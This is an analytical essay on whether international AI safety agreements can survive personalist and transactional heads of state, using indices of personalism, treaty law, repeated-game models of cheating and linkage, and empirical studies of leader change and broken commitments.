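# Whether AI safety agreements can survive personalist and transactional heads of state

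## Personalist leaders, transactional leaders and what an AI safety agreement is

When US President Donald Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he described relations between their countries as a matter between two men. "As long as you and I are in charge ..." he said, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their earlier meetings that year had produced a trade truce, a framework for tariff cuts and an agreement to improve communication on AI-related risks. The agreement on AI risks is a modest example of an AI safety agreement, which is any understanding between governments that aims to reduce dangers from advanced AI, from an incident hotline to a binding limit on training new models.

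Taken literally, Trump's assurance lasts only until his term ends in January 2029, and the US Constitution bars him from winning another. Xi is 73 and faces no term limit, and nobody outside his circle knows who will succeed him. A summit pleasantry is not a legal position, and a treaty legally binds the state no matter who runs it. But a partner who hears two leaders personally guarantee good relations learns nothing about their successors, or about what either leader will do if he changes his mind.

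In *Seva Gunitsky on the Personalist Global Order*, a podcast interview from Telling the Future, the Toronto political scientist argued that China, Russia and the United States now all have personalist leaders, and that such leaders have not been so concentrated among the world's strongest powers since the 1930s. Whether he is right depends on how "personalist" is defined.

### Measuring personalist rule

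A personalist leader is a ruler whose party, military and officials cannot effectively constrain or remove him, so that policy follows his own choices. Political scientists mostly work from a definition by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, which Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, adopt: the extent to which a dictator has "personal discretion and control over the key levers of power". "Extent" matters there. Earlier work sorted whole regimes into boxes (military, party, personalist), whereas the newer measure gives each dictator a score for each year. Coders ask eight questions, four about the party and government and four about the men with guns:

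- Does high office depend on personal loyalty to the leader?
- Did he create a new support party after taking power?
- Does he control appointments to the party's executive committee?
- Is that committee missing, or a rubber stamp?
- Does he personally control the security apparatus?
- Does he promote loyal officers, or force others into retirement?
- Has he set up a paramilitary force or guard loyal to himself?
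- Does he imprison or kill officers from other groups without a fair trial?

A statistical model like those examiners use to grade tests then converts the answers into a score between 0 and 1. Scores tend to climb quickly in a dictator's first years. Writing for Good Authority in 2022, Frantz and Wright put the personalist share of dictatorships at 40 percent, up from 23 percent in 1988.

Half of those questions work poorly in a democracy, where leaders rarely raise private armies and mostly leave the officer corps alone. *Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2021) therefore uses a separate index of ten items, nearly all about the leader and his party, such as whether he founded it, how long he had belonged to it, and whether he had held office under its name. The model is E(Y|θ) = g(δ + βθ), where Y is the answer to one item, θ is the leader's underlying level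 of personalism, δ sets how common a given answer is overall, β measures how sharply the item separates personalist leaders from the rest, and g converts the sum to the scale of the answers. The two items that separate them most sharply are years of experience in an established party (β = 2.52) and having founded one's own (2.46). Having held office as an independent separates them only weakly (0.54). On this scale Venezuela's Hugo Chávez averages 2.55 in his democratic years, and Carlos Andrés Pérez, who rose through an old party, averages −1.34.

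Eight of the ten items describe the leader's life before he took office. This was deliberate, because it keeps the index from simply recording the misconduct that researchers want it to predict, but it also means the index barely changes when a leader gains control of his party once in office.

A bigger worry is that a finding about "personalist leaders" may hold on one measure of personalism and not on another. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, compared six such measures across autocracies and found correlations of only 0.12 to 0.46, whereas eight standard measures of autocracy itself correlate at 0.73 or higher. The personalism measures differ even on Mao. Personalism is also distinct from harsh rule. As Blattman and colleagues note, the Soviet Union after Stalin was thoroughly autocratic but fairly institutionalised.

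### Putin, Xi and Trump

Vladimir Putin is clearly a personalist leader. He ran for re-election in 2018 as an independent, has a National Guard loyal to him, and holds his supporters together with money and personal ties.

Specialists have disagreed about whether Xi is a personalist leader, and some have changed their assessment over time. When China abolished presidential term limits in 2018, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright assessed him against the eight indicators in Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman?* Loyalty to Xi already governed access to high office, and he largely controlled appointments to the party's executive committee and the security apparatus. But he had no private security force, and he had risen through a party that still promoted people partly on competence. They concluded that he had not yet crossed the threshold and was "still a party man".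 *China in Xi's "New Era"* concluded instead that personalistic rule was back. By October 2025, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2025), *A New Era of Strongman Rulers Is Upon Us*, credited Xi with a degree of control that Mao would have envied.

*Terminal Authority* (Ajirotutu, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), however, describes Xi and the party as codependent, the "man" and the "machine". Xi dominates, and his purges have halved the commission that runs the military, yet officials still resist by complying superficially or doing nothing. The party could uphold an AI agreement after Xi's death, but its officials could also quietly fail to carry out one that he made.

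Trump fits the democratic index awkwardly. He did not found the Republican Party, which lowers his score, but he had no career in it, which raises the score. The index captures little of what happened afterwards. In *The Most Troubling Aspect of Trump 2.0 Is the Personalization*, Wright gave Gultasli three signs of capture: Trump controls the party's money (including a personal fund of more than $200 million), decides who wins nominations, and fills senior posts with people who would have no career without him. Wright also named people who do not depend on Trump, such as the Senate leader John Thune and Chief Justice John Roberts, and cited locally run elections as a remaining check. In Gultasli's *The Rise of Personalist Leaders Is Fueling Unpredictable Global Conflict*, Frantz still called the United States a democracy, but noted that Trump had raised the idea of a third term.

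Those domestic checks may matter least in foreign policy. Elizabeth Saunders, a political scientist at Columbia, told Kralev that "we now have the foreign policy of a personalist dictatorship". But *Trump Has Become What He Feared* (Bernstein and Guida, 2026) discusses House Republicans who voted to rein in his war-making powers in Iran, and the Democrats won Congress in the November 2026 midterms. Trump can fairly be read as a personalist leader of his party and, for now, of much American diplomacy, but the state can still replace him on schedule, while Putin and Xi have no set date for leaving office.

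Trump's character explains only part of this. Goldgeier and Saunders argue in *The Unconstrained Presidency* that the checks on presidents in foreign affairs eroded long before he took office. If so, his successor will have the same freedom to drop agreements, whatever his or her character.

### Transactional bargaining is something else

A transactional leader judges each commitment by its immediate return and reopens it when a better trade appears. The term describes how leaders bargain, regardless of how they hold power, so a prime minister who needs a coalition to stay in office can be transactional. A dictator may not be transactional at all. Gunitsky describes personalist foreign policy as the product of private fixations and grievances, and a leader with a fixation may refuse any offer.

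Trump is the usual example of a transactional leader. IP Quarterly lists transactionalism, disruption and high drama among the components of his doctrine, and describes a president who rejects norms and legal constraints to get the best deal he can. Cooley and Nexon (2026), in *The Age of Kleptocracy*, call the standard description of him as transactional a category error, because it assumes that he is bargaining for the national interest. Negotiators of an AI safety agreement who share that assumption will try to make the agreement benefit his country. If he is seeking private gains, that benefit gives him no particular reason to keep the agreement.

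The two traits can also occur together. *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) describes the arrangement from the May 2026 summit as "bilateral, leader-centric, and transactional".

### Legal forms and the rules on leaving

An AI safety agreement can take one of three forms. A treaty, in American usage, needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement is also binding internationally, but the president makes it without that vote. A political commitment, such as a joint statement after a summit, is not legally binding.

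The first two look alike from abroad. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies most of the rules, applies to written agreements between states under international law, whatever their title. China and Russia are parties to it. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts much of the text as customary law.

Article 54 lets a party leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent, according to the text in the British foreign ministry's treaty series (FCDO, 1980). Article 56 covers treaties that contain no exit provision. In the wording reproduced by AALCO, an Asian-African legal organisation, a party may withdraw from such a treaty only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

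Article 62 lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A change of leader would probably fail that test, because everyone foresees elections and deaths. Governments that negotiated because AI was advancing fast would also struggle to argue that they did not foresee a sudden leap in its capability.

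None of these rules protects a political commitment, which a government can abandon overnight without notice. But ICLRC, a centre for international law, quotes Mathias Forteau, who is leading the UN International Law Commission's study of such agreements, as saying that they may still have some legal consequences. On 5 June Fife (2026) presented five draft conclusions on the subject to the Commission. Still, this form best suits a head of state who wants to keep his options open.

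### Five ways an agreement fails

Leaving openly is only one way for an agreement to end, and an AI agreement could fail in any of these:

- Withdrawal: a party announces that it is out. Goldgeier and Saunders cite Trump's exits from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal.
- Violation: a party breaks the terms while claiming to keep them. The Trump administration accuses China of doing this with trade pledges from his first term.
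- Lapse: the end date arrives and nobody renews. The current US-China trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027.
- Forced renegotiation: a party threatens to leave, or to cause pain elsewhere, unless it gets new terms. A government might refuse to go on sharing AI incident reports until the other side sold it more chips.
- Neglect: the agreement formally stands and nobody carries it out. Liu points out that Chinese purchases of American goods can be delayed, reclassified or "quietly revised". The AI equivalent would be a hotline that no official has authority to answer.

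The law on leaving agreements mainly covers withdrawal, which is also the easiest failure to see. Neglect may go unnoticed for years, and it seems a particular risk under personalist rule, where officials have little reason to act on matters the leader ignores. Transactional leaders should be more likely to force renegotiation, because each renewal date lets them demand concessions in return for staying in.

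### Three views of what such leaders do to agreements

Many scholars of personalism think agreements with these leaders are close to worthless. Before the October 2025 Trump-Xi meeting, Frantz and colleagues wrote that any deal would probably be a momentary truce. Strongmen surround themselves with loyalists, so they face few consequences at home for breaking a promise, and their partners know it. Gunitsky gives the example of Trump's summit with Kim Jong Un, which Trump declared a stunning success before North Korea went straight back to building nuclear weapons.

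Trump's view is nearly the opposite. In Shenzhen he spoke of his "very special relationship" with Xi and presented it as the source of results. Xi told him that his efforts "will go down in history". On this account, a leader with firm control of his party can make concessions that a weaker leader could not survive, and can do so without waiting for a hostile legislature. Frantz and colleagues, who are sceptical, accept that the lack of constraints gives both men "great latitude for deal-making", but their criticism concerns what happens after a deal is made. Both views could be right if the same freedom makes agreements easier to reach and to drop.

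Others put more weight on how an agreement works than on who signed it. Liu values the Board of Trade and the Board of Investment, which the two governments set up in 2026, more than any order for soybeans or aircraft, because a standing body "creates a repeatable bargaining table". But she calls them a management device that leaves the hardest questions, including AI, unaddressed. Gunitsky lends the case for standing bodies some support by blaming the instability of one-on-one deals on the lack of any institutional framework beneath them. The Kim summit is only weak evidence that design doesn't help, because its joint statement contained no verification terms that could have failed.

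But Gunitsky also says that personalist leaders hollow out the institutions around them. If they can do that to the bodies that carry out an agreement, good drafting will not protect it. The dispute is therefore about whether an agreement can be backed by someone the leader cannot easily control, such as a foreign partner able to retaliate, or an agency or firm that would lose if the agreement collapsed.

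## What models of repeated bargaining predict

A foreign partner can't go to court to hold a leader to an AI agreement, so its main option is to threaten to stop complying itself. Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to work out when that threat is enough. In this game, two players both gain from cooperating, but each gains more by cheating.

Suppose two governments each choose whether to comply with an agreement or cheat. If both comply, each gets R, the reward. If both cheat, the agreement fails and each gets P, the punishment. If only one cheats, it gets T, the temptation, and the other gets S, the sucker's payoff. The payoffs rank T > R > P > S. Both governments therefore prefer a working agreement to none, but each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat if they play only once.

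### When keeping the agreement pays

Repeated bargaining helps sustain agreements because a government that cheats today can lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. Under the simplest threat, called "grim trigger", each government complies until the other cheats, then never complies again. No harsher threat exists inside the game, so if grim trigger cannot sustain an agreement, milder threats cannot either.

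Whether the threat works depends on how much the leader cares about the future. Let δ stand for his patience, a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.9, he would take 90 cents today over anything less than a dollar next period. Let p be the chance that he is still in office next period, and assume that he values only what happens during his own tenure. A payoff next period is then worth δp times the same payoff now, a payoff two periods away (δp)² times as much, and so on. His options add up to:

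- Complying throughout: R + δpR + (δp)²R + … = R/(1 − δp)
- Cheating now: T + δpP + (δp)²P + … = T + δpP/(1 − δp)

Complying is at least as good as cheating when

δp ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If this holds for both leaders, the agreement can be self-enforcing: each keeps it because keeping it pays better than breaking it.

Suppose a leader gets R = 3 in each period when both sides comply and P = 1 in each period after the agreement collapses, in arbitrary units. If cheating brings a one-time payoff of T = 5, he complies only if δp, his discount factor times his chance of staying in office each period, is at least 2/4, or 0.50. If T = 20, a stand-in for a decisive lead in AI, δp must be at least 17/19, or about 0.89. A leader with δ = 0.95 and a 90 percent chance of staying in office each period has a δp of about 0.86, so he keeps the first agreement and breaks the second. Even a perfectly patient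 leader would have to expect nine or ten periods in office to comply when T = 20, compared with two when T = 5.

In the formula, a personalist leader whom nobody can remove has a high p, which makes him more likely to comply. Xi's p is higher than that of an American president with two years left. Transactional leaders are less likely to comply because their δ is low. Personalist and transactional traits can therefore have opposite effects on compliance, and an impatient ruler for life may be no more reliable than a patient president near the end of his term.

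Assuming a constant p also makes a president look more reliable than he is when everybody knows his departure date. In his last period p is zero, so any gain from cheating is enough to tempt him. His partner can see that coming and has no reason to comply in that period either. Neither side then has anything to lose by cheating one period earlier, and the agreement unravels back to the start. Sahuguet and Conconi, in *Re-election Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, modelled long-lived countries run by leaders with short, staggered terms, and found that full cooperation survives only if the leaders can win re-election, which Trump cannot do.

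This result assumes that the leader values only his own tenure. If he cares as much about his country after he leaves office as before, p drops out of the formula and only δ matters. A president who wants his party to keep power, or wants history to credit him with the agreement, falls between these two cases. The payoffs in the formula also have to be the ones the leader counts, including private gains.

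Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee cooperation. If each side expects the other to cheat, both cheat, and that outcome is also stable, however patient they are. The formula includes the temptation to cheat but not the fear of being cheated, because it omits S, the payoff from complying while the other side cheats. A government that suspects its partner is about to race ahead may cheat first to avoid complying alone.

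Patience can also make an agreement harder to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, added a bargaining stage before the repeated game. Two states hold out over which of two deals to adopt, and then have to enforce the one they choose. The more they care about the future, the more the better deal is worth and the longer they hold out. Suppose the choice is between a 60–40 and a 40–60 split of gains worth 1 a year, and each side loses 0.5 a year without a deal. If they don't settle at once, Fearon's formula gives an expected delay of a little over two years when they discount the future at 5 percent a year, and about seven months at 20 percent.

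These models imply that transactional leaders will sign sooner and cheat more readily. Fearon also notes that if neither side expects a deal to be enforceable, a state may as well concede at any time, since it doesn't intend to keep the terms. A quick signature at a summit is therefore weak evidence that an agreement will last.

### Punishing the leader instead of the country

Under a grim trigger strategy, governments would punish a country forever for what one leader did, but they rarely do this. When Jordan's King Hussein declined to enforce sanctions on Iraq around the 1991 Gulf War, most Arab states cut off aid to Jordan. Within two weeks of his death in February 1999, they were offering his son money and trade, though Jordan's policy had hardly changed.

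In McGillivray and Smith's model, from *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (2000), once a leader cheats, partners refuse to cooperate with him until he leaves office, then resume cooperation with his successor. That gives people in the leader's country a reason to remove him.

Say that removing him costs them K. If they keep him, they get P in every later period. If they remove him, they pay K once and get R from then on. Removal is worth it when

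K ≤ (R − P)δ/(1 − δ)

With R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, they would pay up to 18. Now consider a leader who knows this and who gets Ψ from each period in office, on top of his country's payoffs. Cheating would give him T once and then cost him the job. (McGillivray and Smith let an ousted leader go on sharing his country's gains as a private citizen, and this version leaves out the chance that he loses office for other reasons.) He complies when

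δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + Ψ)

If office is worth 10 a period to the leader, he needs a patience of only 17/27, or 0.63, to keep even the T = 20 agreement, instead of 0.89. The threat of losing office deters him more than the threat of losing the agreement whenever Ψ, the value of office per period, exceeds R − P, as it surely does for most politicians.

All of this depends on K being low. If removing the leader would hurt his people more than restored cooperation would help them, they keep him. He then keeps Ψ whether or not he cheats, so Ψ doesn't affect his choice, and the old condition, (T − R)/(T − P), applies again. Personalist leaders are usually hard to remove, so leader-specific punishment fails with the leaders for whom partners most need it.

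*Punishing the Prince* (McGillivray and Smith, 2008) gives a reason why the people around such a leader tolerate the harm from a broken treaty. It draws on work by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about supporting coalitions, the groups whose backing keeps a leader in office. Members of a small coalition depend on private favours, and they know that the next leader may not include them. They can therefore lose more from a change of leader than from a broken treaty.

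The 2008 version also lets the temptation vary from one period to the next, which suits AI better than a fixed T. Leaders survive each period with a probability of 0.9, office is worth 5, and the extra gain from cheating is a random draw averaging 1. In any period, cooperation breaks down with a probability of

- 0.520 if neither country removes cheats
- 0.013 if only one does
- practically zero if both do.

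The middle figure is surprising because in the 2000 model, leader-specific punishment helped only if both leaders were removable. In the later model, a single removable leader makes the agreement much safer, because the entrenched leader has a reliable partner and more to lose by cheating. By this logic, Xi would have more reason to comply with an agreement if the American president feared losing his job.

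But the size of those improvements depends on the temptation to cheat staying small. Under the distribution McGillivray and Smith chose, a gain from cheating as large as the one in the T = 20 example would occur about once in 24 million periods. People who worry about a sudden breakthrough in AI think a gain that large is much more likely.

A worse problem for AI agreements is that a successor can inherit the gains from cheating. A new leader can reverse tariffs that breached a trade deal, but he would still have a powerful model that his predecessor trained in secret. If partners resumed cooperation once the cheating leader left, his country would regain their cooperation and keep its lead in AI. McGillivray and Smith point out that when removing a leader is easy enough (K below T − R), citizens want him to cheat so that they can keep the gain and then remove him. The leader refuses because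 he would lose office, but a president in his last term will lose it anyway. To prevent this, partners would have to make renewed cooperation depend on the successor giving up the illicit gains, for instance by deleting the model.

Foreign pressure may also strengthen the leader it targets. The political scientist Robert Pape has argued that international anger often raises an autocrat's standing at home. McGillivray and Smith answer that public displays of support show that the leader has to work harder to keep his position, though they accept that he usually keeps it.

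Direct evidence for the theory is hard to find because leaders who can be removed and who expect punishment mostly don't cheat. McGillivray and Smith tested it on trade flows and in laboratory games where leaders played the prisoner's dilemma on behalf of teams. In the games, changing a leader helped teams start cooperating again after cooperation had broken down. Neither setting involves a gain from cheating that lasts after the leader who cheated is replaced.

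The theory suggests that breakdowns under entrenched leaders will be long, lasting until the leader dies or loses power, with a chance to start again afterward. An AI agreement broken by such a leader might be recoverable, but perhaps not for twenty years.

### Linking AI safety to trade

If the threat of losing the AI agreement is too weak to deter cheating, a partner can also threaten to take away something else. Linkage means making a concession on one issue depend on a concession on another. In its strict form, a breach of either agreement ends both, so a leader who plans to cheat may as well cheat on both at once. The simplest model adds up the payoffs from both agreements.

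Let R = 3 and P = 1 on each issue, and suppose that cheating brings T = 8 on AI. The result then depends on how tempting it is to cheat on trade:

| Temptation | Leader's δp | AI alone needs | Trade alone needs | Linked deal needs | Survives if separate | Survives if linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 8, trade 4 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.60 | Trade only | Both |
| AI 8, trade 9 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 | AI only | Neither |

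In the top row, the combined payoffs are T = 12, R = 6 and P = 2, so the linked deal holds if the leader's discount factor is at least 6/10. This leader would have cheated on a separate AI agreement, but he keeps the linked deal. In the bottom row, the payoffs are T = 17, R = 6 and P = 2, which raises the threshold to 11/15, or 0.73. A leader at 0.72 would have kept a separate AI agreement, but because it is linked to trade, a trade dispute ends it too.

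A leader has reason to cheat when his immediate gain, T − R, exceeds his later loss, (R − P)δp/(1 − δp). At δp = 0.65, the loss is about 3.7 on each issue. If cheating gains him 5 on AI and 1 on trade, the AI agreement would fail on its own. If the two are linked, so that cheating on either ends cooperation on both, he would gain 6 by cheating on both but lose about 7.4, and both agreements hold. In a second example, δp is 0.72, the loss is about 5.1 on each issue, and cheating gains him 5 on AI and 6 on trade. The AI agreement would barely hold on its own, but if it is linked to trade, he would gain 11 by cheating on both and lose only about 10.3, so both agreements fail.

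Real governments can also choose how far to cooperate. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, found that when a government values trade and environmental policy independently, linking them strengthens cooperation on the one that was harder to enforce alone and weakens it on the other. Trade ministries may well object to giving up some trade cooperation to strengthen cooperation on AI safety.

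Partners could also choose a less strict, one-way link, using trade to punish cheating on AI but keeping the AI agreement running through a trade war. With the numbers in the table, this saves both agreements in the top row and the AI agreement in the bottom row, which is better than either full linkage or none. But it requires a leader not to use the AI agreement as leverage in a trade fight, and a transactional leader is very unlikely to show that restraint.

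In the models so far, the leader knows his payoffs in advance. In *Issue linkage versus Ringfencing in Trade Agreements*, Long, Richardson and Stähler (2019) model agreements that might turn out badly for a country after it has signed. Each of two issues gives a country a payoff of G with probability q, and a negative payoff of B otherwise. Either country can leave an agreement, and both then get zero from it. If the issues are in separate agreements, a country can leave the one that went badly and keep the other, but if they are packaged together, it has to keep both or leave both.

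The package has an obvious attraction, since a good result on one issue can keep a country from walking out over a bad result on the other. But it is the better choice only if a good result on either issue outweighs a bad result on the other and, in addition,

q(G₁ + G₂) + (2 − q)(B₁ + B₂) > 0

For example, suppose each issue has an 80 percent chance of a good result worth 3. If a bad result costs 1, linking the issues raises each country's expected payoff from 3.84 to 4.22. If a bad result costs 2.5, linking lowers it to 3.65, because countries now bear losses they would rather have escaped.

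Long and colleagues also found that linkage works best when the two issues have similar chances of success, and that it loses its appeal when bad news for one tends to coincide with bad news for the other. That counts against tying a cheap, nearly always useful measure such as an incident hotline to tariffs, which are volatile. Linkage is also less appealing when a new leader may dislike everything his predecessor signed, because that would be bad news for both issues at once.

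### Where AI strains the assumptions

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that both sides prefer mutual compliance to mutual cheating (R > P). Many people in government don't see AI that way. In the game used by *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop AI unsafely earn 2 each per round, while two safe players earn 1 each. With T = 2.4, the formula gives a minimum δp of 3.5, which is impossible. The game becomes a dilemma only when the risk of disaster that builds up over the race is included. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each in total, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety is therefore the better outcome for both only if the disaster risk exceeds about 13 percent.

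A leader who thinks the risk is 5 percent has no agreement worth enforcing, however long he expects to rule. One who fears an uncontrolled race is much easier to hold to an agreement. If he puts P at −10 instead of 1, the T = 20 agreement needs a δp of only 0.57. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats the same two quantities as decisive for an agreement between two powers: how much cheating first improves a state's chance of winning the race, and how much the agreement reduces the chance of a shared catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Under personalist rule, much of this depends on one leader's beliefs about AI, which his successor may not share.

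Partners also can't carry out the threat until they notice the cheating. Fearon's condition has the same form as the one above, but measures patience over the time it takes to detect a violation and respond. A leader whose δp is 0.80 over a year breaks the T = 20 agreement if partners need a year to catch him. If they need three months, his δp over that interval is 0.95 and he keeps it. This assumes his gains from cheating build up steadily. Catching him in three months is too slow if a few weeks of secret training are enough for the breakthrough.

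Partners can also misread the evidence. An unexpected jump in a rival's AI capability might come from a forbidden training run or from a better algorithm that broke no rule. Under grim trigger, one mistaken accusation ends cooperation for good, so governments would want to forgive. But a leader who expects forgiveness has less to fear from cheating. Punishing the leader personally eases this problem, because partners can resume cooperation under a successor without going back on their threat. If the leader is entrenched, however, a successor may be decades away, and a transactional partner is likely to forgive him sooner in exchange for a concession, such as a large purchase of soybeans.

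Repeated play is a fair assumption for a hotline or routine reports of AI incidents, but it is doubtful for limits on the most advanced training, where one side might win outright. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models AI restraint as a finite game without repeated renewals, and suggests that renewals could make agreement easier by giving each side more future cooperation to lose. Fearon's result is a reason for caution, because a longer future also gives each side more to gain by holding out for better terms.

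The most serious difficulty is that an AI race might leave the loser unable to punish. In the standard game a cheat gets P forever after. A cheat with a large lead in AI might get much more. Replace P with W, his payoff per period once the agreement has collapsed, and the condition becomes

δp ≥ (T − R)/(T − W)

Suppose a leader gets T = 20 in the period when he cheats, R = 3 in each period the agreement holds, and W in each period after it collapses. Let δ be his patience and p his chance of staying in office from one period to the next. Raising W from 1 to 2.5 then raises the δp needed for him to comply from 0.89 to 0.97. At W = 3 he is as well off without the agreement as with it, and no amount of patience or job security will make him comply. Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens find related limits on disarmament in a model where states build up military capability over time and go through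 repeated cycles of peace, arms races and conflict. Catching a cheat while his lead is still small would help, and so would any punishment that doesn't depend on keeping up with him in AI.

Trade is one such means. The hopeless AI agreement with W = 3 can be linked to the easily enforced trade agreement in the table's top row (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1). The threshold for the linked deal is (24 − 6)/(24 − 4), or 0.90, which a patient and secure leader could meet. If the AI lead is worth 5 a period instead of 3, the linked deal also fails.

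## Statistics on personalist rulers, leader change and broken commitments

An entrenched ruler has a reason to keep agreements because he can expect many years of cooperation, but nobody at home can remove him for cheating. Repeated-game models can't determine which of these matters more. Political scientists have therefore studied records of what rulers signed, what they broke, and what happened after they died or lost power. There are too few AI agreements to analyze statistically, so the evidence comes from alliances, trade disputes, human rights treaties, military threats and seizures of foreign companies.

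### Who punishes a leader for going back on his word

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for publicly committing to something and then backing out. James Fearon introduced the idea in 1994 to explain why some threats work. A leader who could lose office for bluffing is less likely to bluff, so his opponents take him seriously. The same reasoning applies to promises. For years scholars assumed that democracies were better at making believable threats and promises, because voters can vote a leader out.

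The political scientist Jessica Weeks disagreed. Dictators also depend on others, usually a group of senior officials and officers, who can sometimes remove them. She set three conditions for an audience cost: the insiders must be able and willing to act together against the leader, they must think that backing down is worse than never having made the threat, and foreigners must be able to see that the leader is vulnerable.

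The hard part of moving against a leader is acting together, because an official who does it alone may lose his job or his life. Each one therefore waits until he is confident that the others will move too. A leader who runs the secret police can find out which officials have been asking the others. Nikita Khrushchev did not control the KGB, and the colleagues who ousted him in 1964 secured its cooperation first. Nearly all the top officials kept their posts afterwards.

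Plotting against a personalist leader is more dangerous, because he controls the security service, and less rewarding, because his officials could lose power with him. Kim Il Sung once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo and gave powerful positions to his relatives. Foreign governments could see that nobody would punish him for an empty threat.

Weeks tested the argument on about 1,600 military disputes between 1946 and 1999. In each, one state threatened or used force, and she recorded whether the target responded with military action of its own. If targets resist less when they believe a threat, the rate of resistance is a rough measure of credibility. Holding relative power, geography and other factors constant, she estimated the chance of resistance at:

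- about 27 percent for threats from democracies, single-party regimes and monarchies where the royal family rules collectively
- 37 percent for military regimes
- 44 percent for new democracies
- 48 percent for personalist regimes.

The difference between single-party and personalist regimes matters most for China. If Xi still answers to his party, foreign governments have about as much reason to believe him as to believe an elected leader, but if his purges have freed him from its control, he is among the leaders they have least reason to believe.

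Resisting a threat is different from distrusting a promise, though, and Weeks's second condition may fail for AI. Officials who would punish a leader for a humiliating retreat from a threat might congratulate him for secretly breaking a limit on training to get ahead. In that case, even a Politburo with real power to remove him would not protect the agreement.

### Signing more and complying less

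Olga Chyzh found in 2014 that rulers who dominate their own party sign more international agreements than democracies do and comply with them less. A ruler who faces no penalty for breaking promises is free to make many. In the same year, Mattes and Rodríguez compared how much different types of autocracy cooperate with other states. *Democracies and Autocracies in Regional Integration* summarises their result as showing that more institutionalised autocracies are likely to cooperate and less institutionalised ones are not. The two findings can both be true because signing an agreement is much easier than cooperating for years.

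Human rights treaties are an extreme case. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012) report that autocracies with a record of abuses are more likely than others to sign and ratify such treaties, and that joining improves their conduct only slightly, if at all. In earlier work on the Convention against Torture, they treat signing and then torturing anyway as a ruler's signal to domestic opponents of how far he will go to stay in power.

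Democracies may look reliable partly because they choose their promises carefully. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds examined alliance treaties from 1815 to 2003 in *Careful Commitments*. They argue that democratic leaders expect serious consequences for violating an agreement, so they design agreements they are likely to keep, sometimes by making them flexible or limited.

Compliance rates are hard to compare because governments choose which agreements to sign. Suppose a democracy and a personalist ruler each consider the same 100 agreements. The democracy signs only the 40 easiest and breaks 4 of them, or 10 percent. The ruler signs 80 and breaks 28, or 35 percent. He looks far less reliable, but he may have broken only 4 of the easiest 40, with the other 24 failures coming from agreements the democracy did not sign. Chyzh's approach of modelling signing and compliance as linked choices helps, but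 nobody can observe how a government would have treated a treaty it never joined.

If a personalist leader signs both an easy agreement, such as an incident hotline, and a hard one, such as a binding limit on training, his record on the hotline is weak evidence of what he will do with the limit. A democracy may haggle over the limit for two years because it expects to have to comply.

The study closest to AI in subject is by Way and Weeks, who found that personalist regimes are considerably more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons. A bomb appeals to a ruler who fears that foreigners will overthrow him, and few officials around him can object. Both reasons could apply to advanced AI. But seeking a weapon breaks a commitment only if the ruler has made one. Saddam Hussein's Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi's Libya both ran secret weapons programmes while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty,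 while other personalist rulers either never joined the treaty or left it openly.

### New leaders and new supporting coalitions

The studies discussed so far compare types of ruler. Other studies examine what happens to commitments when the ruler changes, and most of them distinguish a change of leader from a change in the coalition supporting the leader. The Republican coalition stayed in power when George H. W. Bush succeeded Ronald Reagan in 1989, but a different coalition took over when Trump succeeded Barack Obama.

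The CHISOLS dataset, short for "change in source of leader support", records these shifts. According to QoG's *Number of SOLS changes in the year*, coders identify each country's leader and the groups he needs to stay in power, then check whether his predecessor relied on the same groups. They leave out changes that last 30 days or less.

*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) applied this distinction to bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001, examining whether states abandoned them before their scheduled end. In non-democracies, early exits became more likely after a new coalition took power, while in democracies a new coalition made no difference.

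That result contradicts the common worry that frequent elections make democracies' long-term promises worthless. It also suggests that the risk from succession in an autocracy depends partly on who supports the new leader. Partners would have less to fear from a Chinese successor who came from the same networks as Xi and relied on the same generals than from one who had won a struggle against them.

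Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the analysis beyond alliances to UN voting, economic sanctions and trade. Their data cover leadership transitions around the world from 1918 to 2018, according to Rice University's *New Rice book*. Democracies kept their policies on alliances, UN votes and sanctions more consistent than non-democracies did, even when the new leader had different supporters from the previous one. Leeds and Mattes attribute this to the way democracies choose leaders, which discourages sharp policy changes, and to their rules for making policy, which make such changes harder to carry out.

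Trade policy was the exception, becoming more likely to change when a new coalition came to power in democracies as well as non-democracies. An AI safety agreement could resemble either an alliance or a trade deal, depending on how governments write it and who cares about it. A shared protocol for AI incidents has few domestic winners and losers, so a new coalition might leave it alone. Limits on chip exports affect companies with lobbyists, which is another reason not to link them to an incident protocol.

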